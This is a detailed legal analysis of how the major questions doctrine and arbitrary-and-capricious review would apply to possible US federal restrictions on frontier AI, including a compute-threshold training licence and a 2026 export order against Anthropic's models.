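The major questions doctrine requires an agency that claims an extraordinary power to show that Congress clearly authorized it. The agency can lose even if the ordinary meaning of its statute seems to cover its action. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine to block four federal measures between 2021 and 2023. In February 2026 the justices split over the doctrine in the case about President Trump's tariffs. Some justices would not apply it to foreign affairs, which matters for AI because the government defended its June order against Anthropic's models on national security grounds.

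### From cigarettes to student loans

The doctrine grew out of *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to restrict tobacco sales to minors. Its statute covers "drugs", which include any article other than food intended to affect the functions of the body, and nicotine seems to fit that definition. But the FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had passed its own tobacco laws, such as those on cigarette labels. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency 5–4. Justice O'Connor wrote that in extraordinary cases, judges should hesitate before concluding that an unclear statute leaves a decision to an agency.

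Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argues in *The Major Questions Doctrine* (2024) that the early cases only limited Chevron deference. Judges could interpret an important statute for themselves, but they did not start with a bias against the agency. The Supreme Court later turned this limit into a presumption against agency power. Levin complains that the justices never properly defended the change and instead overstated what the earlier cases had held. If the doctrine still only removed deference, it would have had no purpose after *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference.

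| Case | Words the government relied on | Power it claimed | Stakes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Regulations "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | Halting evictions during the COVID-19 pandemic | Nearly $50 billion | Lost 6–3 |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (January 2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Requiring workers at large companies to get vaccinated or take regular tests | 84 million workers | Lost 6–3 |
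| *Biden v. Missouri* (January 2022) | A general power to set safety requirements for healthcare facilities | Requiring healthcare workers to get vaccinated | Millions of workers | Won 5–4 |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (June 2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Shifting electricity generation away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs | Lost 6–3 |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student aid rules | Cancelling student debt | $430 billion | Lost 6–3 |

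In *West Virginia*, Chief Justice Roberts accepted that the statute's words could be defined to support the EPA's reading, but held that this was not enough to justify such a broad power. The agency had claimed the power under a little-used part of the Clean Air Act, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a similar programme.

The difference between the two vaccine decisions, issued on the same day, is relevant to AI rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates dangers at work, and in half a century it had never issued a public health rule as broad as its vaccine rule. The health department already required hospitals to take many precautions against infection. It had not required vaccines before, as the dissenting justices pointed out, but the new rule resembled its usual work. By the same reasoning, the FDA could more easily require tests of an AI model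 that diagnoses disease than the Commerce Department could require tests of every large model.

The government also won *King v. Burwell* (2015), a case about tax credits for health insurance. The justices thought the question too important to defer to the agency, so they interpreted the statute themselves.

### The tariff decision

The most recent case is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. Levin's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the government had collected more than $200 billion by the time it lost.

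On February 20, six justices (Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson) held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. All six joined the part of Roberts's opinion that uses ordinary statutory interpretation. IEEPA lists nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and none refers to taxes or tariffs. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution bars the federal government from taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the act unconstitutional.

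Roberts added an argument from the major questions doctrine, and only Gorsuch and Barrett joined it. He observed that when Congress lets the President set tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and strictly limits features such as the rate or duration. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in about fifty years. To show the stakes, Roberts relied on the government's own projections, including a $4 trillion cut in the deficit and international agreements worth $15 trillion.

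The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because Congress makes them broad on purpose. Roberts disagreed, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. Only three justices joined this passage, but an AI agency could not dismiss it for that reason. The Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*, where Roberts wrote for a majority, and lower courts must follow that decision. A president therefore could not escape the doctrine just by declaring an emergency over dangerous AI models.

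Justice Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the major questions doctrine unnecessary. She paired IEEPA's nine verbs with the eleven kinds of transaction they apply to, which gives 99 possible actions. On the government's reading, only one of them, a tariff, would have raised revenue. She also considered how Congress usually delegates power over tariffs and what earlier presidents had done. Gorsuch wrote that she had all but applied the doctrine herself. Kagan replied in a footnote that she still did not accept it.

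### Gorsuch, Barrett and Kavanaugh on what the doctrine is

Gorsuch and Barrett agreed about the tariffs but disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional power to make laws. Under that rule, a president or agency that claims an extraordinary power must point to clear authority for it, and broad, general words are not enough. He argues that if judges wrongly find a power in an old statute, the mistake is hard to undo, because a president who wants to keep the power can veto any bill that would remove it.

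Barrett treats the doctrine as part of reading a text in context. In *Nebraska*, she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. Few people would take this as permission for two days at an amusement park and a night in a hotel. She argued that a reasonable reader likewise expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. Gorsuch answered that the trip plainly is fun, and that only a separate norm about borrowed authority rules it out. Barrett objected that judges should not reject the most natural reading of a law just to make Congress write more precisely.

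The disagreement between Barrett and Gorsuch could decide a case about AI. Suppose an existing statute let an agency require "any tests it considers necessary before a company distributes software that could endanger national security". Barrett might well conclude that this language authorizes the release half of the sample rule, since it covers testing software before distribution. Gorsuch could ask for more specific language before he let the agency hold back a whole industry's products.

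Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He agreed that they were major but thought Congress had clearly authorized them. To decide whether general words are clear enough, he considers four things:

- whether the government is finding a new power in an old statute;
- how the executive branch has read the statute in the past;
- whether the power fits the official's usual work;
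- whether the wording is obscure or the provision minor.

Kavanaugh relied heavily on President Nixon's 1971 tariff of 10% on most imports, which Nixon's lawyers later defended in court under an earlier statute with the same words. Gorsuch considered the same four factors and thought three counted against Trump. He pointed out that Nixon's was the only such use in 85 years.

Kavanaugh also gave an independent reason for upholding the tariffs. In his view, the doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, because Congress often deliberately gives the President wide discretion there. Roberts limited his answer to tariffs, writing that the Constitution gives the power to impose them to Congress alone, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". His opinion therefore does not settle how the doctrine applies to export controls.

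### When the doctrine applies now

Max Sarinsky, the legal director of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, compared the opinions in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*. By his count, at least five justices, and probably six, would apply the doctrine only if a claimed power meets all three of these conditions:

1. **Unheralded.** The government has not used the statute this way before.
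2. **Transformative.** The power would change the official's or agency's role under the statute.
3. **Of vast significance.** The economic and political stakes are very high.

Sarinsky's count matters because lower courts have disagreed about when the doctrine applies and what it requires. Some applied it to any measure they considered significant enough, sometimes citing a 2022 concurrence in which Gorsuch suggested that political significance or billions of dollars in private costs could be enough. Capozzi describes a smaller case, *Tesla v. NLRB* (2023), in which a federal appeals court used the doctrine in a dispute over whether Tesla's workers could wear union T-shirts instead of company uniforms.

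Three of the six votes Sarinsky counts come from Justice Kagan's group, which never endorsed his three conditions and rejected any special demand for clarity. This makes little difference to an agency defending a rule, since those three justices would require no more of the agency than his conditions do.

He also counts eight justices, or at least five, who use the doctrine only as a guide to the best reading of a statute. The count of eight is hard to accept because it includes Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito. Kavanaugh wrote that the doctrine differs from routine interpretation and matters only where the government would otherwise win. The count of five depends on Roberts, who quoted Barrett's concurrence three times but also demanded clear authorization.

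Levin goes further in his essay for The Regulatory Review, concluding that the doctrine may prove less important than it had seemed. He finds nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that the tariffs would have survived without the doctrine. He also calls Barrett's support for it "nominal at best", because she now describes it as ordinary interpretation.

That underestimates Barrett's version of the doctrine. Sarinsky notes that she and Gorsuch are the only justices who have voted against the government in every recent major questions case, including *Biden v. Missouri*. Her expectation that Congress will make the big decisions has been enough for her to do so each time. The justices' disagreement about the doctrine's basis also doesn't allow lower-court judges to discard it, because *West Virginia* and *Nebraska* were majority decisions and are still binding.

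### The sample rule under the Defense Production Act

If issued under the DPA, the sample rule would probably meet all three conditions. In more than 75 years, no administration has used the act to make companies seek permission for research. The closest precedent is the 2020 hold on exports of masks and gloves, which kept scarce supplies in the country but did not stop anyone from making them.

The sample rule would also change BIS's role under the act from surveying industries to deciding which AI models companies may build. The justices objected to a similar change in *West Virginia*, where an environmental regulator would have taken charge of the country's mix of energy sources.

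Whether the rule is significant enough to trigger the doctrine is more open to argument. The agency could argue that its rule covers only a few companies and that a licence is not a ban. But Capozzi points out that judges consider the whole power an agency claims, not just its first use. In *West Virginia*, the majority noted that the EPA's theory would have let it shut down all coal and gas plants, although the agency had not tried to. Likewise, an agency that can refuse any licence can stop all frontier training.

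Challengers would add that Congress has debated bills on frontier AI without passing a licensing law. The Supreme Court has been more sceptical of agency actions that Congress had repeatedly declined to authorize. This argument is weaker for AI than it was for carbon emissions. Most of the AI bills are only a few years old and some are still pending, so Congress may not have decided yet.

If the major questions doctrine applied, the agency would need clear authorization, and the Defense Production Act contains none. The agency would probably lose even without the doctrine, because Title I deals with contracts and scarce supplies, and section 705 deals with information. Justice Kavanaugh explained in a footnote to his tariff dissent that the doctrine has no role if the agency's claim already fails under ordinary interpretation.

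The doctrine could matter more for a lesser measure, such as the reporting duty that BIS proposed in 2024. Quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations were new, but section 705 already let BIS demand information from companies. The proposal therefore did little to change the agency's role, and a court should not apply the doctrine to it under Sarinsky's conditions. A judge who followed Gorsuch's 2022 concurrence might apply the doctrine anyway, because the duty was politically controversial.

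The doctrine could be decisive if the FTC issued a rule that called releasing untested AI models "unfair". The ban on unfair practices is central to the FTC's statute and broad enough to make that reading plausible, but the FTC has never used it to require approval of a technology before release. Gorsuch would probably find the word "unfair" too general. Barrett and Roberts would look for other signs that Congress wanted the FTC to have this power, and there are few.

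### The June 2026 export order

The order against Anthropic's two models meets the three conditions less clearly. BIS had sent is-informed letters for years, and controlling technology with military uses is its ordinary job. But it had not used a letter to cut off the users of an online AI model, and its published opinions suggested that remote use of software was not an export. Judges would probably call the order unheralded if the government defended it as a control on access, but would be less likely to if the government defended only a control on the models' weights.

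The same distinction affects whether the order was transformative. If letting a foreigner use a model online is an export, BIS can decide which American online services the rest of the world may use, which goes far beyond stopping shipments of chips. A control on weights would be closer to what BIS has always done with blueprints and source code.

The order covered one company and lasted less than three weeks, but the power behind it was much larger because, as Capozzi explains, the government could have sent similar letters to every other developer. A judge assessing the order's significance would have to decide how far the theory extends. The theory would be much easier to defend if it covered only models with dangerous hacking abilities than if it covered all software that people use over the internet.

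Kavanaugh's foreign affairs exception would help the government defend export controls, which are a common tool of foreign policy. Gorsuch accepts that the doctrine may have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own, such as command of the armed forces, but this would not help the government here because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce.

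Gorsuch also gave a narrow reading of *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the government's favourite precedent on foreign affairs. In that case, Congress had let the President ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He also had to consult other governments in the Americas first. The statute covered one class of goods and two countries, while Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter named only two products but covered people from every foreign country.

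A developer might struggle to raise the doctrine against an export order, because ultra vires review requires the violation of a specific prohibition, not just a lack of clear authorization. The doctrine would be more useful to a developer fighting a penalty.

### Counting votes for a security-based restriction

The opinions in *Learning Resources* give a rough indication of how the justices would view an AI restriction that the government defends on national security grounds. The table separates a limit on foreign access from a domestic training licence because the justices may treat them differently.

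| Justices | Limit on foreign access to a model | Domestic training licence |
|---|---|---|
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Ordinary reading | Ordinary reading |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Ordinary reading | Clear authorization, unless they see it as a foreign affairs case |
| Barrett | Ordinary reading, with an expectation that Congress makes big decisions | The same |
| Roberts | Open | Probably clear authorization |
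| Gorsuch | Probably clear authorization | Clear authorization |

Six justices would apparently not require especially clear statutory authority for a limit on foreign access. Three of them reject that requirement in all cases, and the other three reject it in foreign affairs. A challenger relying only on the major questions doctrine would need to persuade at least two of the six.

This count assumes that the Court's membership has not changed. Stanton reported in *Samuel Alito's missed opportunity* (November 4, 2026) that neither Alito nor Thomas had retired or indicated plans to. Democrats had just won a Senate majority, which could block any new Trump nominee. The membership may therefore stay the same for some time, though a justice could die or leave.

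Justices who agree on the method can still disagree on the answer. The same six justices used ordinary interpretation in the tariff case and split three to three. Kagan thought "regulate" plainly did not include taxing, while Kavanaugh thought it plainly did. The six could split again over whether using a chatbot is an "export". Roberts, Barrett and Gorsuch would then decide the case, and two of them have expressly asked for clear authorization in past cases.

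In her ordinary reading of a statute, Kagan also considers whether Congress has ever delegated a similar power and whether earlier presidents claimed it. A challenger could therefore cite the novelty of an AI restriction as evidence of what Congress meant, without mentioning the doctrine. BIS's old opinions on cloud software would help make this argument.

The count is least reliable for the domestic licence. Kavanaugh wrote about foreign affairs, but the sample rule would apply to an American company training a model in Texas for American customers. The government would argue that frontier AI affects military competition with China, so even a domestic limit is part of foreign policy. It could cite Kavanaugh's concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which extends the exception to national security, but no other justice joined that opinion.

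Gorsuch warned that such a broad exception would cover almost anything. He asked whether *West Virginia* was a foreign affairs case too, since climate change could cause mass migration and the collapse of states. The Court has also previously refused to let a security justification settle a domestic dispute. In *Youngstown* (1952), it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, although he said the military needed the steel. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might also be less generous to an agency than to the President, whose role in foreign affairs was central to their argument.

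Courts would therefore probably decide a case about foreign access by ordinary statutory interpretation, and the government could still lose because the argument for treating remote use as an export is weak. A majority of the Supreme Court probably still supports applying the major questions doctrine to a domestic licence.

### Orders against a single company

Most major questions cases have involved rules or nationwide programmes, but the government may prefer to act against one AI developer at a time. Phillips and Baumann (2024), in *The Major Questions Doctrine's Domain*, argue that the doctrine should not apply when an agency enforces a statute. In their view, the doctrine guards against agencies that make law by themselves. They reason that an enforcement case does not bind the public, proceeds under a court's supervision, and matters less than a general rule.

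In *FTC v. Kochava* (2023), a federal judge in Idaho declined to apply the major questions doctrine to the FTC's suit against a company that sold location data, because the agency was only asking a court to interpret and apply a statute. The FTC could make the same argument if it sued a developer for releasing an untested model.

Capozzi, Missouri's solicitor general, wrote his article largely as a reply. He argues that courts supervise rules as well as enforcement, so supervision can't explain treating them differently. An agency that wins against one company on a new theory can use it against the rest of the industry. If the doctrine covered only rules, agencies would also have a reason to avoid rulemaking, which gives the public fair notice and a chance to comment. Phillips and Baumann concede that their approach would push agencies away from rulemaking.

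Capozzi's main example is digital currency. In 2021 the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Gary Gensler, said that only Congress could really address the exchanges where it is traded. The SEC later sued companies in the industry under securities laws from the 1930s. The market was worth about $1 trillion in 2022, and about one in five Americans had invested in, traded or used digital currency. Capozzi thinks the SEC should have needed clear authorization from Congress, whether it was writing a rule or suing a single company.

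He also cites older precedents. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set railroad rates. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), it held that the State Department could not deny a passport to a suspected Communist under a broadly worded statute. Neither decision mentions a major questions doctrine. Barrett reads the railroad case as an ordinary search for what Congress meant, and Baumann does not count it as part of the doctrine.

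The tariff case supports Capozzi better than these precedents do. Trump imposed the tariffs by executive order, without agency rulemaking, and three justices still applied the doctrine. The dissenters did not object that the doctrine covers only rules. But tariffs bind every importer, so the case doesn't settle whether the doctrine applies when the government targets one company.

Capozzi has the stronger argument when the government's theory would cover a whole industry. If the FTC claimed that any release without government-approved tests is unfair, it would be asserting just as much power in a lawsuit as in a rule. A claim that one developer had lied about its tests would not raise a major question, because the FTC has punished deception for decades.

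A court may never consider whether the doctrine applies, because a developer that settles with the FTC or negotiates with the Commerce Department, as Anthropic did in June, gives up the chance to argue that the agency lacked authority.

### Agencies that disclaim their own power

Officials who want less regulation can use the doctrine too. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to identify and repeal rules that were unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, including *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*. That summer, the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It argued, among other things, that Congress had never clearly authorized it to regulate vehicle emissions in order to limit climate change.

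Supporters of this approach say that an agency should not wait for a court to rule that it is breaking the law. Critics object that the doctrine is supposed to protect Congress, and that an agency also disregards Congress when it refuses to use a power a statute gives it.

A court does not have to accept an agency's view that it lacks a power, because *Loper Bright* applies whether the agency claims a power or denies having it. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. If an agency repealed an AI rule only because it believed it lacked authority, and a court disagreed, the agency could not then defend the repeal by arguing that the rule had been bad policy.

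There are few federal AI rules to repeal, but an agency could make future rules harder to defend by disclaiming authority over AI. The FDA lost *Brown & Williamson* partly because it had said for decades that it lacked authority to regulate tobacco. If the Commerce Department now announced that export law does not cover online access to AI models, developers would cite the announcement against any later administration that tried to restrict access. However, one recent statement would carry less weight than the FDA's long record did.

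Developers may also try to use the June 2026 executive order's sentence on mandatory licensing this way, but that sentence does not interpret any statute.

### Whether the doctrine has blocked AI rules

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the FCC, warned in 2023 that the doctrine would block federal AI rules. No court has yet used it to strike down such a rule, mainly because courts have had little to review. A change of president ended BIS's reporting proposal and the AI Diffusion Rule, and negotiations ended the June order before any judge ruled on it.

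The doctrine may have discouraged stricter AI rules. President Biden's officials asked developers for reports, which was legally safer than requiring licences. But they may also have thought reports were the better policy, or that they did not yet know enough to license developers.

The closest test of Wheeler's warning is the FCC's 2024 net neutrality order. Judges put the order on hold under the major questions doctrine but later struck it down without relying on the doctrine. The tariffs failed in a similar way: six judges rejected them on an ordinary reading of the statute, and only three applied the doctrine. An agency that tries to license frontier training under an old statute is likely to lose, as Wheeler feared, but the lack of a suitable statute is a bigger obstacle than the doctrine.

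## Reasons and evidence: arbitrary-and-capricious review of an AI rule

An agency with clear power from Congress can still lose in court if it explains its rule badly. Suppose Congress has enacted clause B, the imaginary 2027 statute on hazardous AI models, and added a power to license training. The Secretary would no longer have to search old statutes for authority, and under *Loper Bright* judges must respect Congress's decision to let the Secretary define the term. A developer challenging the sample rule would then attack the reasons for it as arbitrary and capricious. Only export controls would avoid this kind of review, because Congress exempted them.

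### The State Farm test

The leading case is about car safety. In 1977 the Transportation Department told carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, which protect people who don't buckle up. In 1981, after President Reagan took office, the department's road safety agency repealed the requirement. The agency doubted that it would save many lives, because carmakers had planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts.

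The Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, and it had never explained why it did not. Under the test the justices set out, an agency acts arbitrarily if it

1. relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
2. entirely fails to consider an important aspect of the problem;
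3. gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it;
4. reaches a conclusion so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise can account for it.

The airbag ruling also requires an agency to consider obvious alternatives, though not every policy anyone can imagine. Airbags were an obvious alternative because they were already part of the standard the agency was repealing.

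How the first item applies to the sample rule depends on the statute. If Congress told the Secretary to protect the public from dangerous models, the Secretary could not set the threshold to shield one company from its competitors. The other items all concern the choice of threshold.

### Why 10^26 operations?

For the training licence, the agency has a good reason to use compute, since there is no finished model to test. That reason does not apply to the release test, because by then the model is finished and has to be tested anyway. A challenger would ask why compute rather than performance decides whether the test is compulsory. The agency could answer that compute is an easy first filter to apply and spares small developers the cost of testing. It would still have to explain why a smaller model that performs just as well can be released untested.

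Commenters would propose alternatives, such as the performance clause in the early draft of SB 1047 or the European Commission's power to designate models on other evidence. A Secretary who ignored these alternatives would repeat NHTSA's mistake in *State Farm*, where the agency failed to consider an airbags-only requirement. The Secretary should also explain why a reporting duty like the one BIS proposed in 2024 would not be enough.

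The broad evidence for a compute threshold is good. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, developers who used more compute, power and data have consistently got better performance. The compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

The link between training compute and capability is looser between individual models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an article on why OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the training that follows the main run, and applied it to a smaller model. The same page reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 beat it on software engineering. The agency could not tell from compute alone which of two large models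 is better at attacking computer systems. Challengers would also cite Anthropic's finding that weaker models matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities behind the June order.

Capability also rises gradually, with no sudden change at 10^26 operations. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency need not find the precise optimal threshold, as long as it explains how the threshold relates to the problem. The agency therefore doesn't have to prove that 10^26 is better than 9×10^25, but it does need some evidence that models above the line are much more likely to have dangerous abilities than models well below it, such as government test results for models of several sizes. Without such results, it could cite little more than earlier officials' choice of the same number.

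### Costs, open weights and foreign developers

The agency would have to consider what the rule costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the EPA because the agency had decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary" without considering cost. The EPA later estimated that its rule would cost $9.6 billion a year and that the quantifiable benefits of reducing the targeted pollutants would be $4 million to $6 million. Clause B also uses the word "appropriate".

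The sample rule's costs are delayed products and idle data centres, which companies can price. Nobody can confidently put a dollar value on its main benefit, a lower chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The agency may still rely on benefits it cannot express in dollars if it explains openly why it thinks they are worth the costs.

Safety groups could make the opposite complaint, that the rule is too weak on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The sample rule requires the same test for these models as for online ones, although a developer can withdraw only the online models. The groups could argue that the agency therefore failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.

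Foreign developers are a harder problem because a lab that trains its models in China does not need an American licence. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. An American developer could argue that holding back its model for a year achieves little if people can download an equally capable one after seven months.

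The agency can reasonably reply that seven months gives companies and governments time to fix their software. In June an administration official wanted only a few weeks for that purpose. But this argument supports a short delay before release much better than it supports a licence the agency can refuse indefinitely.

### How the evidence ages

A rule restricting frontier AI development might take 18 months from proposal to final text, and AI developers need less compute every year to reach a given capability. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Anson Ho estimates that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

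Other estimates fall above and below this one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about sixtyfold progress per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates, in which the requirement halves every six to eight months. The slowest of these is an older Epoch AI figure.

If the computation needed to match a given model falls by a factor of *r* each year, after 18 months a developer needs 10^26 / *r*^1.5 operations to match a model that took 10^26 at the start.

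| Estimate | Yearly fall | Fall over 18 months | Operations then needed to match the original 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2× | 2.8× | 3.5×10^25 |
| Older Epoch AI figure, halving every 8 months | 2.8× | 4.8× | 2.1×10^25 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 32× | 3.2×10^24 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50× | 354× | 2.8×10^23 |
| MIRI | 60× | 465× | 2.2×10^23 |

Suppose the Secretary proposes the rule in January 2027 because tests show that a model trained with 10^26 operations can help an amateur make a weapon. The final rule comes out in July 2028. On Ho's best guess, a developer can by then build an equally capable model with about 3% of the threshold, and so needs no licence. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the computing for an equally capable model would cost less than 2% of what it did in January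 2027.

The rule would still cover the most advanced models. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will be about eleven times bigger after 18 months, far above the threshold. But smaller companies will also cross the threshold, with models well behind the frontier. The agency would be licensing a growing number of developers, even though the model that originally concerned the agency would have become exempt.

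These figures are rough. Ho writes that published estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their error bars are included, and that they do not fully capture post-training. One critic calculated that growth rates might be up to nine times slower than those in one of Ho's papers. Much of the gain may also come from better data, including data that developers generate with larger models. Some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Both amounts are far below 10^26, so nobody knows how well such results apply at that scale.

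The agency could not use this uncertainty to avoid addressing the problem. Any competent commenter could calculate that, even at the low end of Ho's range, reaching the original capability would take only about a third of the threshold compute by the time the rule was final.

A threshold that becomes outdated after the final rule is a smaller legal problem. Courts generally review a rule on the evidence the agency had when it issued it, and the Supreme Court warned in *Vermont Yankee* that agencies would never finish a proceeding if each new fact entitled the parties to reopen it. Someone could still petition the agency to change the threshold and sue if it refused, as states and environmental groups did over greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The Secretary would be safer writing a yearly review into the rule, or covering smaller models that match a 10^26 model in tests. Congress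 could also settle the matter by including a way to update the threshold in the statute.

### Unanswered comments and uncertain science

Challengers would rely most on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Ohio v. EPA*. The EPA had ordered 23 states to cut air pollution that drifts into neighbouring states, after calculating which pollution controls were cost-effective across the whole group. Commenters asked what would happen to that calculation if some states dropped out, and court rulings later removed 12.

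The justices voted 5–4 to put the plan on hold for the challengers while the lawsuit continued. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the EPA had probably acted arbitrarily because it had not given a reasoned answer to the concern. Justice Barrett, joined by Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson, dissented, writing that commenters had barely raised the point and that the EPA's method did not seem to depend on the number of states. The dissent offers an AI agency little reassurance, because it shows that even a small omission can stop a major rule.

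The government would cite *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), decided 18 days before *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. Nobody could know this, because no permanent storage site existed. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science. The commission had strengthened its case by discussing the uncertainty openly and using cautious estimates elsewhere in its calculations.

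The Court repeated this principle in *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), when it unanimously let the FCC loosen limits on media ownership despite sparse data on the likely effects. The FCC had asked the public for better evidence and received little, and the justices held that the APA does not generally require an agency to conduct its own studies.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit had found that a 3,600-page environmental report did not adequately address the drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent, and Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion told judges to defer to agencies' choices within a broad zone of reasonableness. He said *Loper Bright* had not changed this deference because that case concerns the meaning of statutes.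 However, the environmental law in *Seven County* only requires agencies to study a project's effects and does not tell them what to decide, so a judge might review a rule that forbids something more closely.

*Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County* are more likely to govern the central judgment in an AI rule, that very large training runs create a serious risk. A judge cannot settle a dispute among experts about what next year's models will do, and the Supreme Court has told judges not to try. *Ohio v. EPA* is more likely to govern the rest of the agency's reasoning. AI companies can afford to file long, expert comments, and the objection that the threshold will become outdated is the kind that sank the EPA's plan, because it concerns whether a calculation still holds after the underlying facts change. An agency is therefore more likely to lose because it ignored a comment than because its forecast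 may turn out to be wrong. The sample rule would probably lose because it sets one fixed number without explanation, but the same number would have a good chance if the agency frankly explained the uncertainty and included a plan for revising it.

### Changing position

Federal policy on frontier AI changed direction in 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. It changed again in 2026 with the June export order and the White House commitments on audits. An agency that now issued the sample rule would have to address its own earlier statements.

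The Supreme Court set the standard for changes in agency policy in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), after the FCC began to punish broadcasters for isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

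The Commerce Department would have the most trouble explaining its May 2025 announcement that the AI Diffusion Rule would have stifled innovation. It could answer that models have since become much better at hacking, which would be a good reason if it had the evidence. It would not have to explain Trump's revocation of the executive order, because the President is not an agency under the APA. BIS also did not abandon an existing policy when it let its 2024 reporting proposal lapse, because it had never adopted the proposal.

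Developers could also argue that they relied on the lighter policy. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a company that broke ground in early 2025 would finish in 2027, just as a licence requirement arrived. The agency would have to weigh this argument and perhaps exempt training runs that had already begun, but it could still impose the requirement. The argument is stronger for a company that can point to an agency's written policy than for one that expected the government to do nothing.

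The latest decision on the subject, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), involved the kind of dispute that would arise once the agency started handling applications. Companies need the FDA's permission to sell new tobacco products. Two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids said the FDA had told applicants that certain kinds of evidence might be enough, then rejected them for lacking better studies. A unanimous Supreme Court found the FDA's decisions consistent enough with its guidance, which had never promised to accept any particular kind of study. But the FDA had also called the companies' marketing plans critical and then not looked at them, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider only whether that made any difference.

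An AI agency would learn from this to keep its testing guidance vague. Developers would want specific guidance, since a company about to spend billions on a training run needs to know which test results will allow it to release the model.

A later administration would have to meet the same standard to repeal the sample rule. It would have to explain its decision, which the road safety agency failed to do in *State Farm*. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, thought an election was a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. But the agency would still have to give reasons beyond the new president's preference.

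### Pretext

An agency must also give its real reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had added a citizenship question to the census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question from the start and had looked for another department to request it. Chief Justice Roberts and four other justices sent the decision back, although Roberts thought the evidence could have supported the question. He wrote that accepting "contrived reasons" would defeat the purpose of judicial review.

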